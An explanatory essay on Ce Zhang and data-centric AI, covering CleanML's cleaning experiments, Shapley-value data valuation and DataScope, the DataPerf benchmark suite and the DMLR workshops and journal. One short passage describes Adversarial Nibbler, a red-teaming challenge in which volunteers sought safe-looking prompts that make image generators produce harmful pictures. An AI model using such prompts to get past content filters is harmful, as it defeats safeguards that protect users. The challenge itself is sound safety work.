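# Ce Zhang and data-centric AI: DataPerf and the DMLR workshops and journal

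## The case for studying datasets, and how Ce Zhang came to make it (to 2022)

Data-centric AI means improving a machine-learning system by changing its data while keeping the model and training procedure fixed. Researchers from universities and companies held several meetings under that name in 2021, and Ce Zhang, a computer scientist then at ETH Zurich, organised one of them. He and many co-authors hold that the data behind such systems deserve as much research as the models.

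### Training, testing and what there is to change

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It learns to do this from examples whose correct categories are already known. Developers divide these examples into a training set, which the model learns from; a validation set, which they use to choose the model and its settings; and a test set, which they hold back to measure the result.

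In *CleanML*, which Zhang co-wrote, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) give a small example of a data-centric improvement, one that comes from changing only the data. They used EEG readings, which record electrical activity in the brain, and randomly assigned 70% of them to the training set and the rest to the test set. They cleaned the data by replacing each value far outside the usual range with an average. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, classified 63.4% of the test cases correctly after training on the original readings and 66.8% after training on the cleaned ones.

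A model-centric improvement leaves the dataset alone and changes the model or the training procedure. With the original training readings but XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, accuracy was 86.2%. In this instance, then, a better model was worth far more than cleaner data. But k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by looking at the training examples most similar to it, went from 82.1% to 95.6% with cleaning, and the authors reached that figure only by changing both the model and the data. (They measured all of these scores on a cleaned test set.)

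### Zhang's career

Zhang studied at Peking University, then took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and spent another year at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher, both under Christopher Ré. Ré became a prominent advocate of data-centric work. According to an attendee's account, *What I Learned From The Future of Data-Centric AI 2021*, Ré told a conference that industrial teams suffered from "new-model-itis", writing one model after another and neglecting the data. He also described a year-long project on chest X-rays in which the choice of model changed accuracy by two or three points, while the quality and quantity of the labels mattered much more. Snorkel AI, the company behind the conference, grew out of Ré's research and sells software for labelling data, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

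At ETH Zurich, Zhang led a group that worked on reducing the computing and data that machine learning requires. In a 2022 talk, *Building Machine Learning Systems for the Era of Data-Centric AI*, he said the group aimed to cut both at least tenfold, so that a task needing ten labels would need one. He is now Neubauer Associate Professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. It is unclear whether he is still chief technology officer of Together, a company building a cloud service for AI, in late 2026. His *About Me* page listed both posts as current in September 2025, but his university profile, as of August 2026, places his time at Together before his arrival in Chicago.

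### The argument

One argument for studying datasets is that bad data can cause problems in AI systems already in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) describe "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data sets off a series of later ones that often surface only after deployment. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people applying AI in areas such as health, farming and conservation (23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa). Of those interviewed, 92% reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more.

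Some of the cases are mundane. Models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed in clinics because of small specks of dust. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers rejected the predictions, and most of the actual attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear.

The 92% is not a failure rate for AI projects in general, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, chose fields where data are scarce, and relied on what people told them, as the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. The most common type of cascade, which 54.7% of interviewees reported, arose when the physical world differed from a system's training data or had changed since. It was followed by a lack of expertise in the field of application (43.4%), conflicting rewards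 among the partners in a project (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%). A cleaning program could find hardly any of these problems in a finished table. The interviews are therefore a good argument for research on how people collect and maintain data, but a weaker one for research on algorithms that repair it.

Another argument concerns benchmarks, the fixed tasks with fixed scoring rules on which researchers compare methods. *Data Excellence for AI*, a paper from Google Research, points out that collections such as ImageNet (for images) and SQuAD (for questions about a text) define the entire world in which models operate, yet researchers keep criticising and improving the models rather than the collections. Fixed tests also saturate. Once the best methods all score near the maximum, the remaining differences are small, and errors in the test's answers may account for some of them. A Class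 Central listing for a talk about DataPerf, a later suite of benchmarks for data work, gives saturation as one reason for building the suite. Saturation is a sound reason to study test sets, but less obviously a reason to study training sets, since a harder test would also solve the problem.

Finally, the advocates blame incentives. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that models brought publications, citations and jobs, whereas improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. *DMLR* (Oala, Maskey and colleagues, 2024), an editorial with 38 authors including Zhang, compares citation counts. In the early 1990s, three researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributed handwriting forms and digitised the results. Others later turned these into MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits widely used in machine learning. On October 4, 2023,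 the three researchers' original publications had fewer than 150 citations combined, while the paper that presented LeNet, a neural network, had 60,000.

That is a ratio of at least 400 to one, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The LeNet paper also contributed a method, and Oala and colleagues note that authors often cite it when they mean the MNIST dataset. An unknown share of the 60,000 citations is therefore credit for data that went to the wrong people, which is a different problem from nobody valuing data. Oala and colleagues also concede that ImageNet and CIFAR, another image collection, brought their creators plenty of recognition. Much of the evidence for neglect comes from people who were building the remedy, including Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo, who both worked on the data cascades study and signed the editorial.

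Oala and colleagues address the obvious objection that machine learning has always been about data, since the field extracts models from data. They answer that researchers alternate between designing an algorithm and applying it to data, and returning to the data in order to design a better algorithm. They describe data-centric research as the infrastructure, methods and communities around this return to the data. This answer describes a real and less fashionable kind of work, but it makes the boundary rather vague. A researcher who studies the data and then changes the algorithm would count as data-centric here, but not under the stricter definition in which the model stays fixed.

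### What cleaning actually did

None of this establishes that better data reliably produce better models. *CleanML* is more informative because it tested the question before recommending anything. Li, Xu Chu and two other authors were at Georgia Tech, and Xi Rao and Zhang were at ETH. They tested the effect of cleaning across 14 datasets, five kinds of error and seven standard models, repeating each comparison on 20 random splits into training and test data. They then used a statistical test to determine whether cleaning had helped, hurt or made no significant difference, and corrected for the number of tests, since some would look significant by chance.

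Li and colleagues obtained these results for individual combinations of dataset, cleaning method and model:

| Error in the data | Experiments | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistencies | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

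Across all 1,204 experiments, cleaning helped in about 35%, made no significant difference in 51% and did harm in 14%. Removing duplicates can do harm because the programs that look for them also flag records that are only similar, and deleting those loses information. Filling in missing values can do harm because the new values are guesses. The row for missing values compares filling them in with deleting the incomplete records, because most models cannot run on incomplete records. More sophisticated tools for filling in values did not do noticeably better than using an average.

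The figure for wrong labels flatters cleaning, in my reading of the breakdown that follows it.

When Li and colleagues corrected labels in the training set, the model improved in 19% of experiments and got worse in 22%. When they corrected labels in the test set, measured accuracy rose in 75%, so most of the apparent benefit came from correcting the test set. They had also introduced most of the wrong labels themselves, by flipping 5% of the labels in four datasets. On Clothing, the one dataset with real labelling mistakes, automatic correction made results worse in 9 of 14 experiments.

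A developer can guard against bad cleaning by trying several methods and keeping whichever scores best on validation data. For outliers, this eliminated the cases where cleaning did harm, but it also reduced the share where cleaning helped to one in eight. For duplicates, cleaning still did harm in three cases out of eight. Cleaning by hand produced better models than the best automatic method when people filled in missing values in one dataset and corrected the labels in Clothing, but hand-written rules for inconsistencies in three other datasets made no difference.

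Li and colleagues also compared cleaning with a model-centric alternative, a small neural network that should tolerate errors. Cleaning did better in 11 of 13 cases with wrong labels and in none of the four with duplicates. The comparison somewhat favored cleaning, because it used the best of seven models for cleaning and only one network for the alternative.

Zhang's public statements from the period are sometimes bolder than this and sometimes just as cautious. In the 2022 talk he described an experiment in which various models, run on dirty datasets, all stopped at 76% accuracy. "This is the best that your data can support," he said. That is plausible, but the models could also have stopped at the same point because they shared a weakness. His group had built a tool for this problem, ease.ml/snoopy, which estimates the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset.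 Zhang said that improving data was "very easy to say but a little bit harder to do", and when asked which cleaning technique to try first, he said that it depended on the application.

### Finding the examples that matter

If cleaning helps only sometimes, it is important to know which examples to fix. Data valuation addresses this by estimating how much each training example helps or harms the trained model. The simplest method is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes. Zhang showed in the talk how this can fail. Suppose a training set has two good examples and two bad ones, and a model scores 1 if it is trained only on good examples and 0 if its training set contains a bad one or is empty. Removing any one example leaves at least one bad one, so the score stays at 0 and all four examples get a value of zero.

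The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could arrive. Here a good example raises the score from 0 to 1 only when it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its value is 1/4. A bad example lowers the score from 1 to 0 when one or both good examples, and nothing else, have arrived before it. That also happens in a quarter of the orders, so its value is −1/4.

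Computing these values is slow because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added example. DataScope, another system from Zhang's group, replaces the real model with a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, for which the values can be calculated exactly and efficiently. On one dataset, Zhang reported that this was four to five orders of magnitude faster than estimating the values by random sampling, and that repairing wrong labels in the order DataScope suggested raised accuracy much faster than repairing them in random order. Random order is a weak baseline, however, and the substitute model works poorly in some situations, such as when certain kinds of example are over-represented. When a listener asked how to check that the values were accurate, Zhang's short answer was that he didn't know.

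### The November 2021 workshop

A shared way of comparing such methods was already on the agenda when Zhang and James Zou, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, hosted a two-day online workshop on November 17 and 18, 2021. They organised it with three graduate students, Karan Goel from Stanford and Kenza Amara and Cedric Renggli from ETH. *Data-Centric AI Virtual Workshop* (2021), the announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gave the purpose as building an intellectual foundation for the new discipline. Stanford ran the first day and the end of the second. In between, ETH ran a session that opened with Zhang and included a panel on regulation.

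The programme for the second day has a 25-minute talk called "DCAI Benchmark". Stanford HAI lists its speaker only as an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, which was Zhang's title. He very probably gave it, since *Data-Centric AI* (2022), Stanford HAI's article about the workshop, reports his remarks there on the same subject. The benchmark was DCBench, which Zou, Zhang and colleagues had just released. It offered hundreds of small puzzles of three kinds: finding the smallest dataset that will still train a model, cleaning a dataset on a limited budget, and finding the groups of cases on which a trained model fails. Zhang told the audience that he and Zou wanted to hear whether they had chosen the right problems and were measuring them in the right way. He hoped DCBench would become part of a larger effort.

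Zou said that creating good datasets had been "an artisanal process", and that the workshop was meant to explore how to make it a matter of principled science and engineering. He also wanted more people to take part in making datasets, so that AI researchers would depend less on collections from a handful of universities and companies.

In 2022 the two organisers, Zou and Zhang, published *Advances, Challenges and Opportunities in Creating Data for Trustworthy AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Weixin Liang, Daniel Ho, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, Fei-Fei Li and Matei Zaharia. The title links the creation of data to trust in the resulting systems, which was also Zou's theme in the workshop coverage. Li and Zaharia held the posts that the workshop programme gives for two of its speakers, so the article involved much the same people. Tadesse, Zou and Zhang later signed the *DMLR* editorial.

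## DataPerf: benchmarks that score the data (2021 to 2023)

The Data-Centric AI Competition scored people on their data before DCBench did. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, announced it in June 2021, five months before the Stanford and ETH workshop. Entrants received images of Roman numerals and a model they could not change. They could remove bad images, correct labels, add new examples or make altered copies of old ones, up to a limit on dataset size. The organisers then trained the model on each submitted dataset.

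Ng's letter *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* (2021) reports that 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The model scored 64.4% with the original data. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) gives 85.8% as the accuracy participants reached and 90.2% as the human level, while Ng puts the winners between 86.0% and 86.4%. On either figure, changing only the data closed more than four fifths of the gap between the model's original accuracy and the human level. That is a large gain, but its size depends on how poor the original dataset was, and there was no parallel contest to improve the model instead.

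The organisers had expected entrants to find and fix wrong labels. Selecting and augmenting images worked better, which fits the mixed results for label correction in *CleanML*. They also found that this kind of contest is expensive to run because every submission requires training a model.

### From a competition to a suite

DataPerf turned the idea into a set of standing benchmarks. Each benchmark fixes the model architecture, training settings and metric, so any difference between two scores comes from the data. Participants submit a selection of training examples, an order for cleaning them or a plan for buying them. The scores appear on Dynabench, an online platform. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, maintains both Dynabench and DataPerf.

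Mattson and Paritosh (2023) justify the design in *Data-centric ML benchmarking* by arguing that training data limits how good a system can be, and that the model only determines how close developers get to that limit. Zhang made much the same claim about the dirty datasets on which all his models stopped at 76%. The claim is difficult to test, because any gain from a better model can be counted as getting closer to the limit.

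A DataPerf workshop took place on July 22, 2022, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop's website, DataPerf (2022), lists data cascades and saturated benchmarks among the reasons for the project. In the conference listing, *DataPerf*, Aroyo, Ardalani and colleagues describe the workshop as a focus for people who would submit to the benchmarks. Ng gave a keynote on his competition, and James Zou spoke on evaluating machine learning in health and science. Zhang was not one of the nine listed organisers, and he does not appear in a longer list of names on the website, which includes Bojan Karlaš from his group at ETH.

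Zhang did not lead the DataPerf paper either. He is 41st of the 47 authors on the version published at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2023), and Mark Mazumder of Harvard is first. Zhang's part is clearer in one of the five tasks, cleaning training data, which the paper calls debugging. MLCommons credits him and Xiaozhe Yao, both of ETH, with developing and organising that challenge. Other teams built the other four.

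### Selecting, buying and attacking

The first round of challenges opened on March 30, 2023, and closed on May 26. All the baseline scores below date from that year.

The speech task uses the kind of model that wakes a phone when it hears a certain word. Participants choose at most 25 or 60 audio clips to train a model on five words, in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. A program had cut the clips out of longer recordings, so some are missing part of the word or include part of the next one. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed words and false alarms. With 25 clips, a baseline that tried many subsets and kept the best scored 0.32 in English, 0.42 in Portuguese and 0.36 in Indonesian. A method built on Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, scored 0.49, 0.47 and 0.37. The benchmark was meant to help languages with little recorded speech, which Indonesian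 represented, but the Cleanlab method gained only 0.01 in Indonesian, compared with 0.17 in English.

In the vision task, participants pick training images for classifiers that recognise cupcakes, hawks and sushi. Mazumder and colleagues report three baselines, with average F1 scores of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78. Their methods and scores are the same as those of the entries that MLCommons placed first, second and third in the challenge. The Cleanlab baseline for speech likewise matches the winning speech entry, which came from a team led by Jonas Mueller, a co-author of the DataPerf paper. The speech results include a simpler method for comparison, but the vision results do not include even a random choice of images, so readers cannot tell from the published vision scores how much careful selection helps.

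The acquisition task simulates a market for data. A buyer with a fixed budget sees five examples from each seller, some summary statistics and a price list, and decides how much to buy from each seller. Across five markets, spreading purchases evenly over the sellers gave an average accuracy of 75.1% (ranging from 73.2% to 77.1%). Spending everything on one randomly chosen seller averaged 71.3%, and always using the same seller averaged 71.2%.

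Two teams shared the prize. A team from Columbia University reached 76.45% by submitting repeatedly until it found the best single seller. The rules allowed this, but no real buyer could do it. A team from Virginia Tech reached 76.17% by matching the distribution of the data. MLCommons describes the Columbia result as 7.92% better than the baseline. However, if the winning figures are averages over the five markets, they beat spreading purchases evenly across sellers by little more than one percentage point.

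In Adversarial Nibbler, volunteers looked for prompts that seem safe but cause an image generator to produce harmful pictures, so that developers could learn what their filters miss. Trained raters checked the submissions, which scored higher if they were varied as well as successful. The challenge had no baseline. By October 2023 it had gathered several hundred distinct prompts. The task produces test cases and involves no model training, so it belongs in DataPerf only because the suite also covers test data.

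### The debugging task

Yao and Zhang's task is to choose which labels a person should check first when there is no time to check them all. DataPerf's *Training Set Cleaning* page links to code hosted by DS3Lab, Zhang's group at ETH.

The organisers take photographs that people have sorted into two categories and corrupt the training labels, flipping some at random and replacing others with labels that a machine produced. Participants receive this noisy training set and a validation set with correct labels, and rank the training examples from most to least harmful. The evaluation program then works down the list. For each example, it corrects the label if it is wrong, retrains the classifier and measures its accuracy on a hidden test set. The score is the share of examples inspected before accuracy reaches 95% of what the classifier achieves with clean labels, so lower scores are better.

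All this retraining is practical because the program trains the XGBoost classifier on lists of numbers instead of the photographs themselves. A pretrained network, ResNet50, has already turned each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers.

Mazumder and colleagues give three baselines. Going through the examples in storage order required inspecting 53.50% of them, and random order required 51.75%. DataScope, the data-valuation system from Zhang's group, required 15.54%. In a training set of 1,000 images, that would be about 155 inspections, compared with 518 in random order.

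Zhang's group therefore supplied both the test and the only serious baseline. The challenge provided some outside check, since a team from the company Akridata won with 11.58%. According to MLCommons, the team looked for imbalances in the dataset, studied the classifier's weaknesses, worked in repeated rounds and used Shapley values as part of its ranking. Akridata did not release its code, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Shapley values contributed.

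The simulation is easier than real cleaning in one respect, because its inspectors always supply the right label. Scoring also stops at the first step that reaches the target accuracy. Accuracy on a finite test set fluctuates slightly as labels change, so a method could reach the target a little early by luck.

### What one example is worth

The average over orders that defines the Shapley value has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand. Let u(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on a subset S of the N training examples. The value of example i is then

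φ(i) = (1/N) × Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every subset S that does not contain i, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The result is the average change that i makes to subsets of each size, averaged over the sizes.

Suppose there are three examples, A, B and C, and the model scores as follows:

| Training set | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
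|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Adding A to an empty training set raises accuracy by 0.2. Adding it to a single example raises accuracy by 0.1 if that example is B and by 0.2 if it is C, for an average of 0.15. Adding it to B and C together raises accuracy by 0.1. The average of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 is 0.15, which is A's value. B has the same value by symmetry. Adding C lowers accuracy by 0.1 in every case, so its value is −0.1. The three values add up to 0.2, the difference in accuracy between training on all three examples and training on none.

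Someone with time to inspect only one example should therefore choose C. Its label may be correct, since an unusual but accurately labelled example can also mislead a small model. The value measures the effect of adding or removing an example, which is not quite the same as the effect of correcting it.

The table needed eight trained models, one for each subset. N examples have 2^N subsets, so 20 examples would need more than a million models, and for 1,000 examples the number of models would have 302 digits.

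### How DataScope avoids the count

The usual workaround is to sample. A program adds examples in random order, retrains as it goes and averages the change each example makes. This still requires training many models. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* that it could take an hour for 1,000 examples.

DataScope's substitute model, k-nearest neighbours, makes the retraining unnecessary. In the simplest version, with one neighbour, the model gives each validation case the label of the most similar training example. If the training examples are ranked from most to least similar to that case, the fourth determines the prediction in exactly those subsets that contain it and leave out the first three. The later examples make no difference. A standard formula for combinations gives the number of such subsets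 of any size, so the program can count them without listing them or training anything. It does this for each validation case and adds up the results. The running time grows roughly as N log N with one neighbour and as N² with several, rather than as 2^N.

Ruoxi Jia, Zhang and others had already shown in 2019 that this shortcut works for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Karlaš and colleagues extended it to cover the data preparation that comes before training. Developers rarely train on raw data without first joining tables, rescaling numbers or making altered copies of images, and the errors are usually in the original records. Deleting one photograph may remove ten rotated copies from the training set, and deleting one row from a table of customers may affect every purchase that customer made. DataScope tracks which original records each training example depends on and includes this in the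 count. The count remains manageable for three common patterns, in which a record produces one training example, produces several, or is combined with records from side tables. With several neighbours, the time can grow as N⁴ when tables are joined, compared with N² when each record produces one example.

DataScope cannot handle some pipeline steps exactly because they depend on the whole dataset. For example, a step might rescale a column by its average, which changes when a record is removed. DataScope approximates these steps by calculating such values once on the full dataset and reusing them for every subset. With this approximation, it could handle most of about 500,000 real pipelines from Microsoft.

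In the 2022 experiments, DataScope was 100 to 1,000 times faster than sampling when the final model was logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for XGBoost. Its rankings were about as useful as those from sampling for repairing labels, and sometimes more useful. In a talk that year, Zhang gave a figure of four to five orders of magnitude, which is at or beyond the top of this range. The peer-reviewed version, *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024), gives a more modest example, in which DataScope took 1.5 seconds and sampling took 55 or 611 seconds, depending on the number of rounds. With a million training examples, DataScope took minutes.

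Most of these tests used extremely dirty data. Karlaš and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 50% by default, and the tasks had two categories, so the starting labels were no more informative than coin tosses. All the guidance came from a clean validation set, which costs money to create and which many teams do not have.

Karlaš and colleagues recommend going back to sampling where the substitute model works poorly, though sampling is slow. Fairness was also harder to improve than accuracy. Correcting every label could leave a model less fair to men or women than before, and a ranking that took fairness into account did not always prevent this. The version that worked best recalculated the values after each round of repairs, which is practical only because the method is fast.

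### After the first round

Several tasks relied on participants not to cheat. In the speech task, they had the evaluation clips on their own computers and agreed not to inspect them. DataPerf's kit for testing debugging methods offline included the correct labels. Mazumder and colleagues write that the server would rerun each debugging method on hidden tasks, which would catch anyone who had copied the answers. They planned to extend this protection with a "Closed Division", in which participants would submit an algorithm and the organisers would run it on a training set the participants had never seen.

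The Closed Division does not appear to have opened. The *Training Set Cleaning* page mentions an open and a closed division, but the task's technical documentation supports only the open one, and the paper still described the Closed Division as a future plan in October 2023. When MLCommons announced the winners, it promised details of a 2024 round soon. In April 2026 the code repository, MLCommons' *DataPerf*, still listed only the 2023 challenges and mentioned neither a later round nor the Closed Division. It directs newcomers to the leaderboards on Dynabench, but it is unclear whether these still accept entries. DataPerf was supposed to continue beyond a single competition, but the evidence so far points to only one round.

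### Do small classifiers tell us anything about large models?

The speech task uses two simple classifiers trained on a few dozen clips, and the debugging task uses XGBoost. The results may not apply to foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, because the value of an example depends on the model that learns from it. In the EEG case from *CleanML*, the same cleaning improved logistic regression by 3.4 points and k-nearest neighbours by 13.5. DataPerf's classifiers also start from features that a pretrained network has already extracted, so the benchmarks cannot address errors in that network's training data. Zhang said in 2022 that a single training run may cost a couple of million dollars, which makes it impractical to retrain a language model after each corrected label.

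Some of this is hard to avoid in a benchmark. The Roman-numeral competition had shown how quickly training costs add up, and fixed features let anyone with a laptop take part. Real products also often put a small classifier on top of a pretrained network, so the tasks are not artificial. A little evidence suggests that DataScope's rankings transfer to neural networks. Karlaš and colleagues used the rankings to repair labels, then trained ResNet-18, an image network, further on the repaired data. Accuracy rose faster than with random repairs. But the task was sorting pictures of clothes, and they compared the rankings only with random order.

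Other competitions have also fixed the model and had entrants compete on the data. DataComp, in 2023, did this for filtering pairs of images and text, and DCVLR, held at NeurIPS 2025, asked entrants to choose up to 10,000 examples for teaching models to reason about images and language. Neither shows that a method that did well in DataPerf would do well on a large model. The objection is therefore strong against treating DataPerf's scores as advice for training large models, but weaker against the format itself. DataScope's approach may be better suited to systems that already work by finding neighbours. *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values* (Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to recommendation systems of that type. Karlaš is a co-author, but Zhang is not.

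## The DMLR workshops and journal (from 2023)

On July 29, 2023, two months after DataPerf's first round closed, a workshop at ICML in Honolulu brought together several groups of data researchers under a new name, Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR). The organisers counted it as the third in a series, after a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on data-centric AI and the 2022 DataPerf workshop, but did not count the online meeting that Zhang and James Zou hosted in November 2021. ICML's *DMLR Workshop* lists 16 organisers, with Zhang first.

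Oala and colleagues report that Andrew Ng spoke that day about the growing relevance of small datasets, Dina Machuve about collecting data for farming in East Africa, and Olga Russakovsky and Vikram Ramaswamy about social bias in image collections. Panellists thought that systematic methods for building datasets lagged behind those for building models, although the tools were catching up. Isabelle Guyon of Google proposed a peer-reviewed journal to which AI agents would contribute.

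There were also more than 100 posters, and several dealt with the large models that DataPerf had left out. *DoReMi* adjusted the mixture of data sources to train language models faster. *Skill-it!*, which Zhang wrote with Christopher Ré and five others, proposed choosing a language model's training data according to the skills the data teaches.

Late in the day, Zhang led a 15-minute session to announce a DMLR journal and discuss it with the audience. The programme describes the speakers as selected members of an advisory board but names only Zhang.

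### The later workshops

Zhang is not among the listed organisers of either workshop in 2024. The first took place at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. ICLR's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)* lists 17 organisers, including Xiaozhe Yao, who had run DataPerf's debugging challenge with Zhang. The theme was science, and on its website the DMLR (2024) community asked for papers on topics such as managing the vast datasets of CERN and NASA and offered the best submissions a talk in the United Nations programme AI for Good.

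The second, at ICML in Vienna in July, was about datasets for foundation models. In the call for papers, *Data-Centric Machine Learning Research Workshop at ICML 2024*, Fatimah Z (2024) presented it as a joint effort with AI for Good and the people behind the DataComp competition. Only five of the 19 organisers had also organised the Honolulu meeting. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, by Jiachen Wang, Ruoxi Jia and two others, is among the posters in ICML's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)*. It addressed the heavy computation required for retraining, which had largely confined data valuation to small models. Jia had earlier worked with Zhang on the nearest-neighbour shortcut that DataScope uses.

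The Vienna workshop appears to have been the last under the DMLR name, though a small successor would be easy to miss among the 44 workshops that ICML (2026) announced and the 102 that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for December. Workshops on the subject continued under other names. ICML's *DataWorld* (2025) shared two organisers with the Vienna workshop, Ludwig Schmidt and Thao Nguyen, and covered which lessons about curating data carry over from one field to another. In 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop on data for foundation models.

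### A programme for public datasets

Luis Oala, of the company Dotphoton, led the editorial that turned the Honolulu discussions into a programme. The journal published it in May 2024. Zhang is listed 35th of 38 authors.

The programme is mainly about public datasets. Oala and colleagues observe that the leading systems of the 2010s relied on open collections such as ImageNet, whereas companies such as OpenAI now routinely keep their training data private. They want new public datasets with detailed descriptions, which many people would refine and update, much as programmers maintain shared code. For sensitive data they suggest data trusts, legal arrangements that govern who may use the data and how. They mention Delhi's open traffic data and a Swiss platform for sharing health data as places to try them.

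This is quite different from ranking mislabelled photographs, and it responds to a more serious problem, since outsiders cannot clean or value data they cannot see. But the editorial mostly lists projects for readers to join, without targets or an order of priority. It also does not explain who would pay for the constant maintenance that a changing dataset needs, since giving the dataset away brings in no money.

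### Did the field need another journal?

In the announcement on DMLR's website, the journal's founders gave four reasons for starting it, one of which was timing. NeurIPS had a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, but it ran only once a year and accepted 36.46% of submissions in 2022. The founders argued that researchers had to wait another year to resubmit the other papers, more than 60% of the total, and that this made it harder to bring students into the field.

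Authors have to wait for the next NeurIPS only if they insist on the same track. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and its sister journal TMLR already took papers all year round. The stages in DMLR's submission guide add up to about ten weeks, but the journal tells authors to expect a decision in four to six months, or up to ten months in exceptional cases. For most authors this is still quicker than waiting for the next NeurIPS.

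The founders also wanted somewhere to publish long, detailed papers. DMLR has no page limit, and a 2026 paper on the visual skills of AI models runs to 93 pages. But JMLR publishes articles "in all areas of machine learning", so it never formally excluded work on data. It did lack reviewers and rules specifically for data. DMLR requires anyone submitting a new dataset to document it, give reviewers access, confirm its licence and explain how they will host and maintain it. I think the need for such reviewers and rules is the best argument for a separate journal, and it would apply to short papers too.

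The third reason was that methods for making datasets should count, as well as the finished datasets. But researchers could already submit methods papers to the main programmes of the big conferences, and DMLR has published few of them. By a rough count from the abstracts, more than two thirds of its 75 papers to early November 2026 mainly present or test datasets and benchmarks, while fewer than ten mainly propose a new method.

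Finally, the founders wanted special issues on particular topics. JMLR's website has a section for special issues, so publishing them did not require a new journal. The closest DMLR has come to one is a group of at least five chapters on running AI competitions, which appeared in its ordinary volumes.

### How DMLR reviews a paper

Authors submit papers through OpenReview, a website for peer review. An editor-in-chief looks at the paper within two weeks and either rejects it or passes it to an action editor, who handles it from then on. The action editor can also reject it before review if it is outside the journal's scope, breaks the format or is clearly too weak. Otherwise the action editor recruits three reviewers and asks for their reports within four weeks.

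The authors then reply and revise. DMLR's home page describes this phase as open-ended, while the submission guide allows three weeks, with extensions on request. The action editor then has a week to accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions or reject it. Authors can revise and resubmit a rejected paper, but the journal treats it as a new submission. Authors can also submit an expanded version of a conference or workshop paper if more than 30% of it is new. The journal charges no fees to authors or readers.

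DMLR's reviewers are anonymous but know who the authors are. The journal allows this because authors often have to host a dataset somewhere, which usually reveals their identity. However, a famous name or university may sway a reviewer. This would hurt newcomers most, and the founders had started the journal partly to help students. Authors must declare conflicts of interest such as family ties and recent collaborations, but these rules don't address the influence of reputation.

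Anonymous submission is sometimes possible. The Vienna workshop let authors submit anonymously, and the DataWorld organisers planned to hide authors' names from all reviewers. DMLR could offer anonymity at least to authors who have no new dataset to host.

The journal's pages are also inconsistent about what becomes public. According to the home page, only accepted submissions do. According to the submission guide, papers, reviews and discussions become public after the decision, which seems to include rejected papers. The difference matters to authors whose names are on their submissions.

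### The editors, and Zhang's part

As of August 2026, DMLR's home page listed six editors-in-chief: Zhang, Merve Gürel of TU Delft, Joaquin Vanschoren of TU Eindhoven, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, Guyon of Google, and Newsha Ardalani of Meta. Vanschoren had helped to create the NeurIPS track in 2021, so the journal is unlikely to have been founded in opposition to it. The assistant editor, Zach Xu, is at the University of Chicago, where Zhang also works. Yao helped to publish the accepted papers.

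Zhang can reasonably be called a co-founder of the journal, since he announced it in Honolulu and is one of its chief editors. But there is no sign that the idea was his alone. The founding announcement attributes the journal to years of discussion among several communities and names Gürel as executive editor. Zhang's only paper in the first three volumes is the editorial.

### What the journal has published

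The DMLR journal began accepting submissions in October 2023. Its volume pages list 27 papers dated 2024, 13 dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026 (through early November). At least four of the papers began as workshop posters in Honolulu, and another began as a workshop poster in Vienna.

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026), in DMLR's third volume, is a study of errors already present in Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of images of skin conditions. DataPerf's debugging task, by contrast, used label errors that the organisers had introduced. Gröger and colleagues gathered 496,377 judgements from 933 medical crowd workers and had experts review the results. They found that 4% of the images were off-topic, 21% were near-duplicates and 32% had wrong labels.

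The benchmark compares how well methods rank faulty images ahead of the rest. Some were very good at finding near-duplicates, but wrong labels remained difficult to detect. Unlike DataPerf, the benchmark scores only how well a method finds errors, not whether fixing them improves a model. *CleanML* had shown that finding errors well does not always lead to a better model.

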